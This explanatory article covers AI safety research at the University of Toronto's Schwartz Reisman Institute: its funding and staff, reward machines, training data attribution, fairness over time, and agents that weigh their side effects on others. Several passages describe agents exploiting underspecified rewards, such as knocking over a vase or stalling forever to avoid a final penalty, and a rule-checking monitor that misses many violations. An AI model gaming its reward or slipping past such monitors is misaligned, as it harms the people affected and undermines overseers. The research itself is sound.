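# AI safety research by computer scientists at the Schwartz Reisman Institute, University of Toronto

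## The institute, its computer scientists and the problems they study

The Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society (SRI) is an interdisciplinary research institute at the University of Toronto. Its members study how powerful technologies, especially artificial intelligence, affect people and societies. It is named after Gerald Schwartz and Heather Reisman, a married couple who in 2019 headed the private equity firm Onex and the bookseller Indigo, respectively. In March of that year they gave the university $100 million, the largest donation in its history according to the University of Toronto's *$100-million gift from Gerald Schwartz and Heather Reisman will power Canadian Innovation* (2019). BNN Bloomberg's *Gerry Schwartz, Heather Reisman donate $100M to AI research* (2019) reported that the gift would also help build a 750,000-square-foot complex for scientists and startups,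 so its size does not show how much SRI can spend on research.

Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, was the first director and stepped down at the end of 2023. David Lie, a computer security researcher, took over on 1 July 2024 for a four-year term, according to the University of Toronto's *AI safety, cybersecurity experts take on key roles at Schwartz Reisman Institute*.

Technical AI safety is one part of the Schwartz Reisman Institute's work. The institute's *Our Community* reports more than 180 member researchers in 20 disciplines, while its *Research* reports the same number of researchers in 28 disciplines. Three of the eight research leads are computer scientists. The others work in law, psychology, media studies, English and drama, and the philosophy of science. The institute's projects include a survey of public opinion on AI in 21 countries, a working group on AI and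 human rights, and a program that adds ethics lessons to undergraduate computer science courses.

### The people, and their other employers and funders

Sheila McIlraith is a professor of computer science and SRI's associate director and one of its research leads. She studies sequential decision making, or how a machine should choose a series of actions when each one changes the situation for the next. Toryn Klassen completed his doctorate at Toronto in 2021 with McIlraith as one of his two supervisors, and is now a postdoctoral fellow in her group. In *Toryn Qwyllyn Klassen*, he lists his recent topics as fairness over time and the side effects that follow when someone states an objective incompletely.

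Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud, both associate professors of computer science, hold Schwartz Reisman Chairs in Technology and Society for 2024–29. Grosse spent years studying how neural networks train and now applies that knowledge to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on the values their makers intend. Duvenaud works on evaluating AI systems for dangerous capabilities and on what might happen to societies once machines can do most human work. In July 2025, he and colleagues held a workshop on that question with SRI's support. Other computer scientists with SRI posts or affiliations include Ashton Anderson, Nisarg Shah, Zhijing Jin, Chris Maddison and Nicolas Papernot.

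All four also have ties to other organisations. Grosse and Duvenaud are founding members of the Vector Institute, a separate AI research institute in Toronto. McIlraith, Grosse and Duvenaud hold AI chairs from a federally funded national programme run by CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. Grosse's chair dates from 2017, two years before the gift that created SRI, and CIFAR's *Roger Grosse* also records a renewal in 2023. The Vector Institute's *Toryn Klassen* lists Klassen as a CIFAR AI Safety Postdoctoral Fellow. Schmidt Sciences, an American philanthropic organisation, made Grosse a senior fellow of its AI2050 programme in 2024 and McIlraith in 2025, for separate projects.

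Grosse and Duvenaud were both working at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, when the university announced the two chairs in 2024. Duvenaud left that October. Grosse is still a member of technical staff on Anthropic's alignment science team, where he works on tracing a model's behaviour to its training data. He studies the same subject at Toronto, so it is hard to credit that research to one employer.

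### What a connection to the institute amounts to

SRI's name appears alongside research for several reasons, and not all of them are good evidence of who made the research possible. A chair provides funding: Duvenaud's curriculum vitae, *David Kristjanson Duvenaud*, lists the Schwartz Reisman Chair among his grants at $500,000 in Canadian dollars. His CIFAR chair brought $750,000 in 2021 and the same amount on renewal in 2026. A leadership post such as McIlraith's involves helping to run the institute, but it is not evidence that SRI paid for any particular experiment.

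An affiliation listed on a paper shows only that the author holds a post there. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) describes training a software agent to weigh its effects on others. Of its four authors, only McIlraith lists SRI; Klassen and the other two list the computer science department and the Vector Institute. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) has six authors, two of whom, McIlraith and Grosse, list SRI. It is also a rare overlap between their lines of work, since it is about Grosse's subject and McIlraith is a co-author.

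Both papers acknowledge SRI, in the same words, for "a rich multi-disciplinary research environment", but they credit their funding to other organisations. Both list the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council of Canada (NSERC), which funds university research for the federal government, and the CIFAR chairs programme. Microsoft Research also helped to fund the 2021 work, and some of the resources for the 2025 work came from the Province of Ontario and from companies that sponsor the Vector Institute.

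The loosest tie is shared activity, such as the Toronto AI Safety Reading Group, a joint initiative of SRI, the Vector Institute and the computer science department. Klassen and McIlraith organise it, and anyone can attend. Klassen opened it in February 2021 with an overview of the field, and by 18 November 2026 it had met 55 times. Its sessions have included both lines of research: Klassen presented work on planning to avoid side effects in January 2022, and Grosse spoke in May 2024 on the difficulty of tracing training data at scale. Guests from elsewhere have spoken on many other topics, including attacks on chatbots and California's AI bill SB 1047. The group now meets less often, with 14 sessions in 2023 and five so far in 2026.

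### The federal grant

In July 2024, NSERC announced a larger public grant of $5.6 million over four years for Lie and 18 co-applicants at Toronto, Concordia, Waterloo and York universities (NSERC, 2024). NSERC and the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), Canada's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, each pay half. The team receives $1.4 million a year, the full amount that NSERC's call offered for a large project.

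Communications Security Establishment Canada's *CSE and NSERC to fund research* (2024) sets out the goals of the project, titled "An End-to-End Approach to Safe and Secure AI Systems". The researchers are to find ways to train models when reliable labelled data are lacking, without relying on outside models they cannot trust. They are also to develop techniques that make models robust, fair and interpretable, and to write guidelines that help organisations comply with regulation and pass audits. The project rests on the view that safety depends on the whole pipeline, because a weakness in the data carries through training into use, and a check at any single point can miss it.

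Six of the 19 researchers belong to SRI. The University of Toronto's *SRI Director David Lie and CS collaborators awarded $5.6 million* names them as Lie, McIlraith, Shah, Papernot, Marsha Chechik and Igor Gilitschenski, and lists eight more professors from the computer science department. Grosse and Duvenaud are not on that list. Lie said that CSE does not traditionally give much to academic research. The funded research is unclassified, but some team members must also travel to Ottawa during the grant to do classified research at CSE, according to the University of Lethbridge's *NSERC-CSE Research Communities Grants*, which carries the text of the call.

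NSERC's funding record lists Lie as the recipient, most of the team has no post at the institute, and only part of the project concerns the problems that McIlraith and Grosse are known for, so the money should not be counted as SRI's own. Wang and colleagues thank NSERC but mention neither CSE nor this project.

### An agent does what its reward says

McIlraith's group works on a problem in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

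A household robot has to carry a cup of coffee to a table across a room. The floor is divided into squares, like a chessboard, and the robot moves one square at a time. Researchers often use toy environments like this, called gridworlds, because they are small enough for a person to check what the best behaviour would be. The *state* is everything about the situation that matters at a given moment, which here means the robot's square and whether the vase in the middle of the room is still standing. An *action* is a step in one of four directions. After each action the robot receives a *reward*, which is a number. The designer wants the robot to hurry, so every step has a reward of −1, and the episode ends when the robot reaches the table. A *policy* is the rule by which the robot picks an action in each state.

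To compare policies, the robot needs to look further ahead than the next step. The *value function* gives, for each state, the total future reward that the agent can expect if it follows a given policy from there:

V(s) = the expected sum of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the next action, r₂ for the one after, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one. When γ is 1, later rewards count as much as earlier ones.

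Now the table is four squares away in a straight line, with the vase on the second square. The straight route takes four steps, so the starting square has a value of −4 under the policy that goes straight ahead. Walking round the vase takes six steps, so the value is −6. A robot that learns well will therefore knock over the vase. The designer cared about the vase but left it out of the reward, so the robot breaks it even though the learning worked correctly. This is an underspecified objective, and the broken vase is a negative side effect, meaning an undesirable change that the stated objective permits.

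The obvious fix is to add a penalty of 10 for breaking the vase. The straight route then scores −14, so the robot walks around the vase. But this fix requires the designer to think of the vase first, and a real house also contains a sleeping cat, a wet floor and a child's half-built tower. Dario Amodei and colleagues argue in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment may implicitly give no weight to the others. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues retell a grimmer example from Stuart Russell, in which a robot sent to a coffee shop kills the customers standing between it and the counter.

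A designer may struggle to write a reward because the task is hard to put into numbers, for instance when it has several steps that must be done in order. McIlraith and her colleagues developed reward machines for this problem. A designer may also define the task clearly but leave out its effects on other people. *Be Considerate* addresses this second problem. In both cases, the designer has to foresee the problem or find a method that does not depend on foreseeing everything that could go wrong.

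### Nobody can readily tell which data produced a behaviour

When a trained model does something unexpected, Grosse wants to know which training examples were responsible, so that researchers can then look into the mechanism. Finding those examples is called training data attribution.

For example, a program might estimate how long a walk will take by multiplying the distance in kilometres by θ, the minutes per kilometre. Here θ is the program's only *parameter*, a number that training adjusts. The training data are three walks: 1 km in 12 minutes, 2 km in 24 minutes, and another 1 km that somebody mistakenly entered as 30 minutes.

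The *loss* measures how wrong the program is on its training data, here as the average of the squared errors. If θ starts at 20, the program's predictions for the three walks are off by 8, 16 and 10 minutes, and the loss is 140. The *gradient* is the slope of the loss, or how fast the loss rises or falls as θ changes. At 20 the slope is positive, so a slightly lower θ would give a lower loss. Training lowers θ a little, measures the slope again, and repeats until θ settles at 15, where the slope is zero and the loss is 90. The program now predicts 45 minutes for a 3 km walk.

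Forty-five minutes seems slow, and the mistaken entry may be the cause. With only three examples, this is easy to check by deleting the entry and training again. θ then settles at 12 and the prediction falls to 36 minutes, so the mistaken entry added nine minutes.

A large language model has billions of parameters, and its gradient has one component for each of them. Many training examples change the same parameters, and the final values don't show which example caused which change. The natural test of an example's influence is still to delete it and train the model again, but doing this for every example takes far too much computing, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) points out. A single retraining is also unreliable, because the starting values of the parameters and the order of the examples depend on chance, so two runs on identical data can produce different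 models. Researchers have to average over many runs to separate the effect of the missing data from chance. To get a reliable standard for one of their experiments, Wang and colleagues had to fine-tune 1,000 versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on a modest collection of text.

Besides its uses in safety, attribution can help people find mislabelled data or trace an output to its source in a copyright dispute. Grosse is interested in using it to explain surprising behaviour. The method he has done most to scale up is influence functions, which use the slope and curvature of the loss to estimate how deleting a training example would have changed the model, without training it again.

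## How reward machines specify a task

Suppose the household robot no longer starts with the coffee. It has to fetch a cup from the kitchen, deliver it to an office, and never step on the vase. An ordinary reward function depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. If the state is only the robot's square, entering the office with coffee is the same as entering without it, so a reward for entering the office also goes to a robot that never went to the kitchen. Adding a reward for visiting the kitchen makes things worse, because the robot can collect it repeatedly by walking in and out.

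The right reward depends on what happened earlier. Researchers call this a non-Markovian reward, because in a Markovian process what happens next depends only on the present state. A designer can make the reward Markovian for this one task by adding "has coffee" to the state. Reward machines do the same for a large class of tasks, in a form that people can read and learning algorithms can use. According to Klassen's list of publications, McIlraith's group introduced them in 2018, a year before the gift that created SRI.

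### A machine for the coffee task

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, use nearly this task as their running example. They define a reward machine as a finite-state automaton, which is a small set of states with rules for moving between them. Its parts are:

- **Propositions:** events that are true or false at each step. Here they are coffee, office and vase.
- **States:** a finite set, separate from the squares on the floor. Here u₀ means "no coffee yet" and u₁ means "carrying coffee". The machine starts in an *initial* state, u₀, and the task ends when it reaches a *terminal* state.
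- **Transition function:** the rule that gives the next machine state, from the current one and the events that are true.
- **Reward function:** the rule that gives the reward for the same combination.

A separate program, the labelling function, examines each step the robot takes and reports which propositions are true. The whole machine fits in six lines:

| Machine state | Events | Next machine state | Reward |
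|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee yet) | vase | end | 0 |
| u₀ | coffee, no vase | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | anything else | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ (carrying coffee) | vase | end | 0 |
| u₁ | office, no vase | end | 1 |
| u₁ | anything else | u₁ | 0 |

The robot starts with the machine in u₀ and cuts through the office. The office proposition becomes true, but the machine stays in u₀ and the reward is 0. In the kitchen, coffee becomes true and the machine moves to u₁, again with no reward. The robot then walks back and takes the same step into the office as before, but the machine is now in u₁, so the reward is 1 and the task ends. If the robot had stepped on the vase at any point, the task would have ended with no reward. Some later definitions, such as the one in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), use separate terminal states for success and for unrecoverable failure.

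The robot's policy now chooses an action based on the pair (square, machine state). With 100 squares and two machine states, there are 200 pairs. The reward is Markovian again over these pairs, so standard algorithms work. One machine state is enough to reproduce any ordinary reward function. More states allow sequences, loops, alternatives and standing prohibitions, but a finite machine cannot count without limit.

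### Learning from steps the robot did not take

The best-performing learning method in the paper is counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM). It builds on Q-learning, in which the robot keeps an estimate q for every combination of square, machine state and action. The estimate is the total future reward it expects if it takes that action and then acts as well as it can. After each step it corrects the estimate:

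new q = old q + α × (reward + γ × best q available next − old q)

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and γ is the discount factor. Suppose every estimate starts at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. When the robot wanders into the office without coffee, ordinary Q-learning learns only that this step earned no reward. CRM replays the step as if the machine had been in each of its states. In u₁ the same step would have ended the task with a reward of 1, so the estimate for entering the office with coffee rises from 0 to 0.5, although the robot has never held any. The next time the robot steps onto the square outside the office, the estimate for doing so with coffee rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.23. The robot therefore learns part of the delivery route before it finds the kitchen.

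The replay is valid because the machine state affects the reward but not the robot's movement. When the estimates are stored in a table, as they are here, CRM is guaranteed to reach the best policy in the long run, as long as the robot keeps trying every action in every state.

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested the method on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints. The robot had 1,000 time steps to run back and forth between two points, with a reward of 1,000 per lap and a small penalty for using force. By the end of training, CRM averaged nine laps across 20 runs. A hierarchical method, which learned each leg of the lap as a separate skill, averaged about six because it reached each point at full speed and overshot. DDPG, the standard algorithm that both methods build on, did no better than random after 30 million steps and more than three days of computing.

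One task was designed to expose CRM's weakness. The robot had to run in one direction past a chain of markers, with a reward only at the last one, so replaying steps in other machine states rarely produced a reward. The hierarchical method reached the end in under 90 steps, while CRM took 120 in some runs and was unreliable overall. CRM also needs more computation per step. A single-task run in the office gridworld took 11.9 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds for ordinary Q-learning.

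### Extending the method

Later work addressed four practical limits. One is that people may not want to write automata by hand. Toro Icarte and colleagues recount that in 2019 Alberto Camacho and others in the group showed how to translate several formal languages into reward machines, including linear temporal logic, which has operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". In that logic, the coffee task becomes "eventually coffee, and after that eventually office, and always not vase". Designers can then use whichever of these languages they prefer, and the learning algorithm needs to handle only reward machines.

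The original method also assumes a labelling function that never errs. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, describe a mining robot that must dig up gold and take it to a depot but cannot reliably tell gold from pyrite. At one pyrite square, it puts the chance of gold at 60%. If the robot accepts the likelier answer, the reward machine advances and the robot delivers pyrite.

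Keeping a probability for each machine state can also fail. If the robot digs at that square twice and treats the two guesses as independent, its confidence that it has gold rises to 84%, and to 99% after five digs. It has learned nothing new, since each guess repeats the same mistake. The paper proposes training a model to predict the machine state directly from the whole history. Of the three approaches, only this one remains consistent when the robot sees just part of its surroundings.

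Some tasks need more memory than any finite machine has. For example, a robot in a maze may have to find a treasure and return by exactly the same path, however long it is. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack, a list from which the machine can remove only the top item. The direction of each outward move goes on top of the stack. To return, the robot repeatedly takes the top direction off the stack and moves the opposite way.

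The policy needs only the top item of the stack. This matters a great deal for learning because after ten moves there are more than a million possible stacks but only four possible top items. In tests on 5×5, 10×10 and 20×20 mazes, the agent given only the top item solved all three, while an agent given the whole stack solved only the smallest. Of two agents using a rival design based on counters, one solved one maze and the other solved none, though a time limit probably cut their episodes short. On another task, one of the counter-based agents did as well as the best stack-based one.

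The stack also helped in a test with continuous movement, where the agent had to touch eight numbered balls and then recall, in reverse order, whether each number was odd or even. On the larger of two maps, only the agent with the pushdown machine learned the task. A neural network with its own memory failed, but it had to discover the structure that the machine supplied. The lead author works at Utrecht, and Klassen and McIlraith list SRI among their affiliations.

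The remaining limit is that someone must write event detectors for each environment. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) instead train the detectors on recorded behaviour in which every event is labelled. With these detectors, the agent can run any reward machine built from those events and calculate its own rewards. It also learns to estimate how close it is to making each event true or false, and combines these estimates to judge its progress on the whole task, which guides it when rewards are rare.

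The training data consisted of only 5,000 random walks in a gridworld of coloured shapes and 350 recordings of a simulated robot arm with drawers and boxes. One gridworld task was to visit a red, a blue and a green object in order while avoiding triangles, with a reward of 1 for success and −1 for touching a triangle. The agent averaged 1.00, and the best of three systems trained without the reward machine's structure averaged −0.14. With the arm, the agent held up a red box for 1,538 time steps on average, about twice as long as the longest hold in its training data. It was less reliable at finding a green box that might be in a closed drawer, scoring 0.61 out of 1. The three comparison systems scored zero on every arm task.

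The experiments still used a hand-written program to label the recordings, so they reduced that labour but did not remove it. *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026), from Imperial College London, goes further by having a language model write the reward machine and a model that interprets images detect the events. Because these detectors also make mistakes, the system tracks how likely each machine state is.

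### Fairness needs a record of the past

Memory matters for fairness too. In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) imagine sending 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. Under one plan, country A receives 20,000 doses in each of the first two months and country B receives the same in the last two. Under the other, each country receives 10,000 every month. Both plans give each country 40,000 doses, but the first leaves B with none for the first two months.

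To compare plans, the authors keep a running record of how well each party has done and combine the figures into a score. One standard choice is Nash welfare, which multiplies them together. Counting doses in units of 10,000 gives:

| End of month | A first, then B | Equal shipments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| 2 | 4 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| 3 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| 4 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
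| Sum | 24 | 30 |

The plans tie at 16 if they are scored only at the end, which is called long-term fairness. Periodic fairness adds up the monthly scores and favours equal shipments. Fairness can also be assessed at every step, or whenever some condition holds, such as the delivery of another million doses.

A policy based only on the current situation cannot be fair in these senses, because it has no record of who has already received what. The FairQCM algorithm adds that record to the state and generates counterfactual experiences from it, much as CRM does. It needed less experience than methods that learned from the full history or used a neural network's memory. But the record can grow as the process continues, so *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes giving older allocations less weight, which keeps the record bounded. Neither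 method determines which measure of fairness is right.

### Checking rules written in ordinary language

Many rules for AI agents exist only as prose, in regulations, company policies and users' instructions. In *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026), Pitis, Alamdari, Jessica Tang, Klassen and McIlraith check an agent's output against such rules while the agent is running. All five list the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute as affiliations. They thank SRI for its research environment and include the NSERC–CSE grant among their funding.

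Someone first has to turn each rule into narrow yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the response cite the regulation it is applying?" The verifier, a language model with four billion parameters, processes the conversation and the agent's output once. It then gives probabilities of yes, no and not applicable for each question separately, so adding one question cannot change the answer to another. On one high-end graphics processor, it answered 1,000 questions about a text of roughly 4,000 tokens (word fragments) in 1.81 seconds.

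After further training on the EU AI Act and two other sets of rules, the verifier was 88.8% accurate on artificial conversations with questions drawn from those rules. GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model without that training, was 83.9% accurate. The gap was smaller on health-privacy and payment-card rules absent from the training, where the verifier scored 77.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 75.5%. In a separate set of dialogues containing rule violations, the verifier ranked the broken rule first 97.6% of the time, so it is useful for deciding what a larger model or a person should examine.

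It did worse on 50 real calls about insurance benefits. The trained versions wrongly passed 19% to 26% of violations, usually with high confidence, so a person who reviewed only the doubtful cases would miss most of these errors. The authors have not tested it against an agent trained to get past it. They recommend it for monitoring and for referring cases onward, but not as the only safeguard. It could also serve as the event detector in systems that check rules about the order of events, which would connect it to the group's work on temporal logic.

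### Requirements that nobody wrote down

A reward machine is easier to inspect than a reward function buried in code or learned by a neural network. Li and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that auditors could read, simulate and formally verify the rules before anyone deploys the agent. In the coffee task, a short proof shows that a robot that steps on the vase can never earn the reward if the labelling function is correct. Only one line of the table gives a reward, that line requires the vase proposition to be false, and any earlier step onto the vase ends the task.

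Larger machines are harder to check. One of the gridworld tasks needed a machine with 10 states and 18 transitions. When Li and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o to write that machine from an English description, each of its five attempts had one wrong transition, while OpenAI's o3 model got it right every time. The researchers could find the errors because they knew exactly what the machine was supposed to do.

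Without the vase proposition, the reward machine for the coffee task is still valid, but the robot will again break any vase on its shortest route. A person who thinks of the vase will notice the omission faster in a short table than in a long program. Formal verification cannot fill the gap, because it compares the machine with a requirement that somebody has stated, and a machine without a vase proposition cannot express one about vases. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that reward machines do not in general solve the problem of negative side effects. Pitis and colleagues' verifier has the same limitation, because it checks only the questions that someone has given it.

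## How a learning agent can take account of its effects on others

In *Be Considerate*, part of the robot's reward depends on an estimate of how well others will be able to do once it has finished. Breaking a vase then counts against the robot if it leaves somebody worse off, so the designer does not have to list things to protect. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues define negative side effects as those that impede the future wellbeing or agency of others. In the final version of the paper, which appeared at a 2022 conference on autonomous agents, both Klassen and McIlraith list SRI as an affiliation.

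### One agent learns and the others come afterwards

The paper's example is a kitchen that university students share. A robot learns to cook there, and the students come in only after it has left. The students follow fixed policies, and the robot can't direct them or offer them anything. The paper uses this set-up instead of multi-agent learning, in which several agents learn together, because people in real settings may not cooperate reliably, "if they deign to cooperate at all".

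The robot does not know exactly what the students will want, so it works with a set of possible value functions and a probability for each. They may belong to different people, or they may be different guesses about one person. The robot's reward is then:

- **Every step before the last:** α₁ × r₁
- **The last step:** α₁ × r₁ + γ × α₂ × F

Here r₁ is the robot's ordinary reward, γ is the discount factor and F is a score for the state the robot leaves the room in. The two caring coefficients, α₁ and α₂, weight the robot's own reward and the prospects of others, respectively. The robot ignores its own reward if α₁ is 0 and everyone else if α₂ is 0. It can still learn by ordinary Q-learning.

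In the vase example, the straight route scored −4 and the way round scored −6. Suppose that a broken vase lowers the owner's value by 10, and that α₁ and γ are both 1. If α₂ is 1, the straight route's score falls to −14 and the robot walks round. If α₂ is 0.1, breaking the vase lowers the score by only 1, to −5, and the robot takes the straight route. The robot's choice switches at an α₂ of 0.2, where the owner's loss counts as much as the two extra steps of walking round.

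### Three ways to score what the robot leaves behind

The paper gives three main definitions of F. The first is the expected value for others. The second is the worst case, the lowest value that any possible value function gives to the final state. The third penalises negative change, so the robot loses reward for making things worse but gains none for making them better. It takes the lower of the initial and final values for each value function, then averages the results.

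The three can disagree. Suppose that persons A and B each have a weight of one half, and that the robot's own cost is the same whatever it does:

| Outcome | Value for A, B | Expected value | Worst case | Penalty for negative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | −2, −8 | −5 | −8 | **−5** |
| X | −7, −1 | **−4** | −7 | −7.5 |
| Y | −5, −6 | −5.5 | **−6** | −6.5 |

If the robot uses the expected value, it brings about X, because B gains 7 and A loses only 5. With the worst case, it brings about Y, where nobody is below −6, although A and B together do worse than if it had done nothing. With the penalty, it does nothing, because B's gains earn no credit and A's losses still count. Even the penalty does not rule out all harm, because an agent can still cause a side effect and do just enough good to cancel it out, as Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues noted in their 2021 preprint.

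The same split appeared in an experiment with six agents who all wanted to play with the same doll. An agent that learned from the expected value left the doll near the majority, and one that learned from the worst case left it where the walk was shortest for whichever agent was furthest away. The penalty version put the doll back where it had been, since moving it would have left at least one of the six worse off. An agent with no extra term carried the doll away.

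### The kitchen tests

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues had already proposed a related method in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020). Their agent earns extra reward for staying able to do tasks it might receive later, so it has a reason not to break things it may need. But the reward covers only tasks the agent would do itself, with its own abilities. Without discounting, the simplest form of this reward is a special case of the expected-value version in *Be Considerate*, one in which every value function is the agent's own.

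Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues compared the two in four kitchen scenarios, with both caring coefficients at 1 and a cost of 1 per action. The table gives the extra steps for the robot, then for the next agent:

| Method | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra term | 0, cannot finish | 0, cannot finish | 0, cannot finish | 0, 0 |
| Own future tasks | 1, 0 | 1, cannot finish | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
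| *Be Considerate* | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In Salad, a robot that leaves the fridge open spoils the remaining ingredients. Both methods teach it to close the door, because the robot would need the food if it cooked next. In Peanut, the next cook has an allergy and the robot does not. A robot that imagines only itself cooking next wipes the kitchen down in one step, while the considerate robot spends two steps disinfecting it. In Salt, the robot is tall and may put the salt back on the top shelf, which means an extra step for a shorter cook. In Cookies, the robot spends one step turning on an oven it doesn't need, which saves the next agent two steps.

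The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out these differences and gave the robot the next agent's exact value function. The baseline also lacks the reference state that Krakovna and colleagues' full method uses to compare the outcome with what would have happened otherwise. So the tests show that the abilities of others can matter, but they don't show how well a robot would do if it had to find out about the allergy.

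### How much to care

In the Craft-World experiment, two agents must each collect materials, unlock a factory with the only key, and make a box, one after the other. When α₂ is 0, the first agent leaves with the key and the second can never make its box. A small positive α₂ is enough to make the first agent return the key on its way out, with little or no loss to itself. As α₂ rises further, the first agent starts carrying materials to the factory for the second, and the two agents' average reward falls.

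This fall follows from the formula. With both coefficients at 1 and no discounting, the first agent maximises the sum of the two agents' rewards, so no other setting can give a higher average. If the coefficient on the other agent's reward is above 1, the first agent will give up more reward than the other gains.

The 2021 preprint also has a version in which both agents work at the same time and the first also receives the second's reward, multiplied by α₂, at every step. When the first agent kept the key, it scored −24 and the second scored −123, including a penalty of 100 for never finishing. Returning the key lowered the first agent's score by one point and raised the second's by 90, so it was worth doing once α₂ exceeded 1/90. When α₂ exceeded 1, the first agent let the second use the key first, which swapped their scores from −25 and −33 to −33 and −25.

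A designer can also give each person a separate coefficient. In one test, the shortest path to an exit crossed a garden whose owner lost 20 points whenever anyone walked through. The agent crossed the garden when the owner's coefficient was 0 and went around it when the coefficient was 1. At 10, the agent lost 50 points by building a fence, which forced a third agent to take the longer path as well.

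### Protecting what others are able to do

Another version needs less information about what others value. It uses *options*, which in reinforcement learning are ready-made skills, each with a policy, a set of states in which it can start and a rule for when it stops. F becomes the probability that the next agent can start its task from the state the robot leaves behind.

The test was a mail room with one key and three places to store it. Five agents might need the key next, and the robot treated each as equally likely. Two of them could enter Room 1, which was nearest, four could enter Room 2, and all five could reach a distant common area. The parameter α₂ sets the most extra steps the robot will take to turn an impossible task into a possible one. The robot left the key in Room 1 when α₂ was 1, in Room 2 when it was 5, and in the common area when it was 25. Choosing the common area over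 Room 2 raises the chance that the next agent can get the key from 80% to 100%, which is worth only one extra step when α₂ is 5 but five when it is 25.

This version counts only whether a task can start, not how hard it will be, so it treats a key on a very high shelf the same as one by the door. A variant in the same paper multiplies each option by its value.

### Objections and replies

Since the robot is penalized for harm only when it finishes, it may score higher by never finishing. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, γ is 0.9, α₁ and α₂ are 1, and the robot will leave behind an F of −20. Finishing now scores −1 + 0.9 × (−20), or −19. Wandering forever scores −10, because discounting shrinks the penalties for later steps towards zero.

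Proposition 1 of the paper rules out stalling when there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward, and some policy is certain to finish from any state. An agent that might never finish then faces an infinite expected penalty, while the policy that is certain to finish has a finite one, so every optimal policy finishes. The proof also needs α₁ to be above 0, since otherwise the steps carry no penalty for the agent. Outside these conditions the incentive to stall can remain, which the paper lists as a limitation.

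Obtaining the value functions is a harder problem. According to the preprint, an agent could learn them by observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but a wrong distribution could make the agent harmful. *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, a 2022 workshop paper by Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, sketches a procedure in which the robot samples goals that a person might have, learns a good policy for each one and estimates the resulting values. But the sketch assumes that the person can do the same things as the robot, which was false in the Salt scenario.

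In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), Tong, Lu and colleagues raise the same objection and try to do without other people's rewards. Their agent, developed mainly at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, generates random reward functions and learns from its own experience what each state would be worth under them. It then applies those estimates to another person's position. They tested it on a scenario from a Chinese story in which a boy breaks a water vat to save a drowning child. The agent's stated task was only to reach a goal square quickly.

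Across the four layouts with a person trapped in a vat, the agent rescued them in more than 99% of episodes. In the simplest layout without a person, it left 99% of the vats intact, compared with 4% for an agent that learned from the task reward alone. The penalty version of *Be Considerate* would not reward such a rescue, because the person is already trapped at the start, but the expected-value version would.

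Tong and colleagues did not test their method against the one in *Be Considerate*. Their method also works only because the agent can fall into a vat itself and so learn that being stuck is bad. A robot that cannot have an allergic reaction could not learn from experience that having one is bad, so the difficulty in the Peanut scenario remains.

Rewards may also be on different scales for different people. If A's numbers in the earlier example were ten times larger, leaving things alone would score better on both expected value and worst case, even though nothing about B had changed. The coefficients could correct for this, but Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues concede that the right settings may be hard to determine. They also point out that somebody could set a coefficient so that the agent deliberately reduces the wellbeing of others. A negative α₂ would have this effect. They suggest testing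 a learned policy in varied simulations, which would help to catch mistakes but would not stop a designer who intends the harm.

The preprint justifies its use of small gridworlds on the grounds that they are common in this area of research. They are, but they cannot show whether the method would work in a real kitchen. The preprint suggests that it would be interesting to consider other agents in SafeLife, a more complex environment where other researchers had tested a method that protects only the agent's own abilities.

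### Planning when the rules of the world are known

The group applied the same idea to symbolic planning, where the agent has a model of what each action does and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches its goal. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues distinguished three kinds of side effect. A *fluent* side effect is any change to the facts beyond what the goal required. A *goal* side effect makes it impossible for someone to reach a goal. A *policy* side effect stops someone's particular plan from working, even if they could still reach the goal another way.

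Their main example is a robot truck that leaks oil on its way to a factory. Animals cannot cross the oil, so the direct route cuts a beaver off from a tree and some wood, and a raccoon off from a fountain. The truck can clean up to three squares. By cleaning the right ones, it lets the beaver still reach the tree and the raccoon still reach the fountain, though the raccoon has to take a different path.

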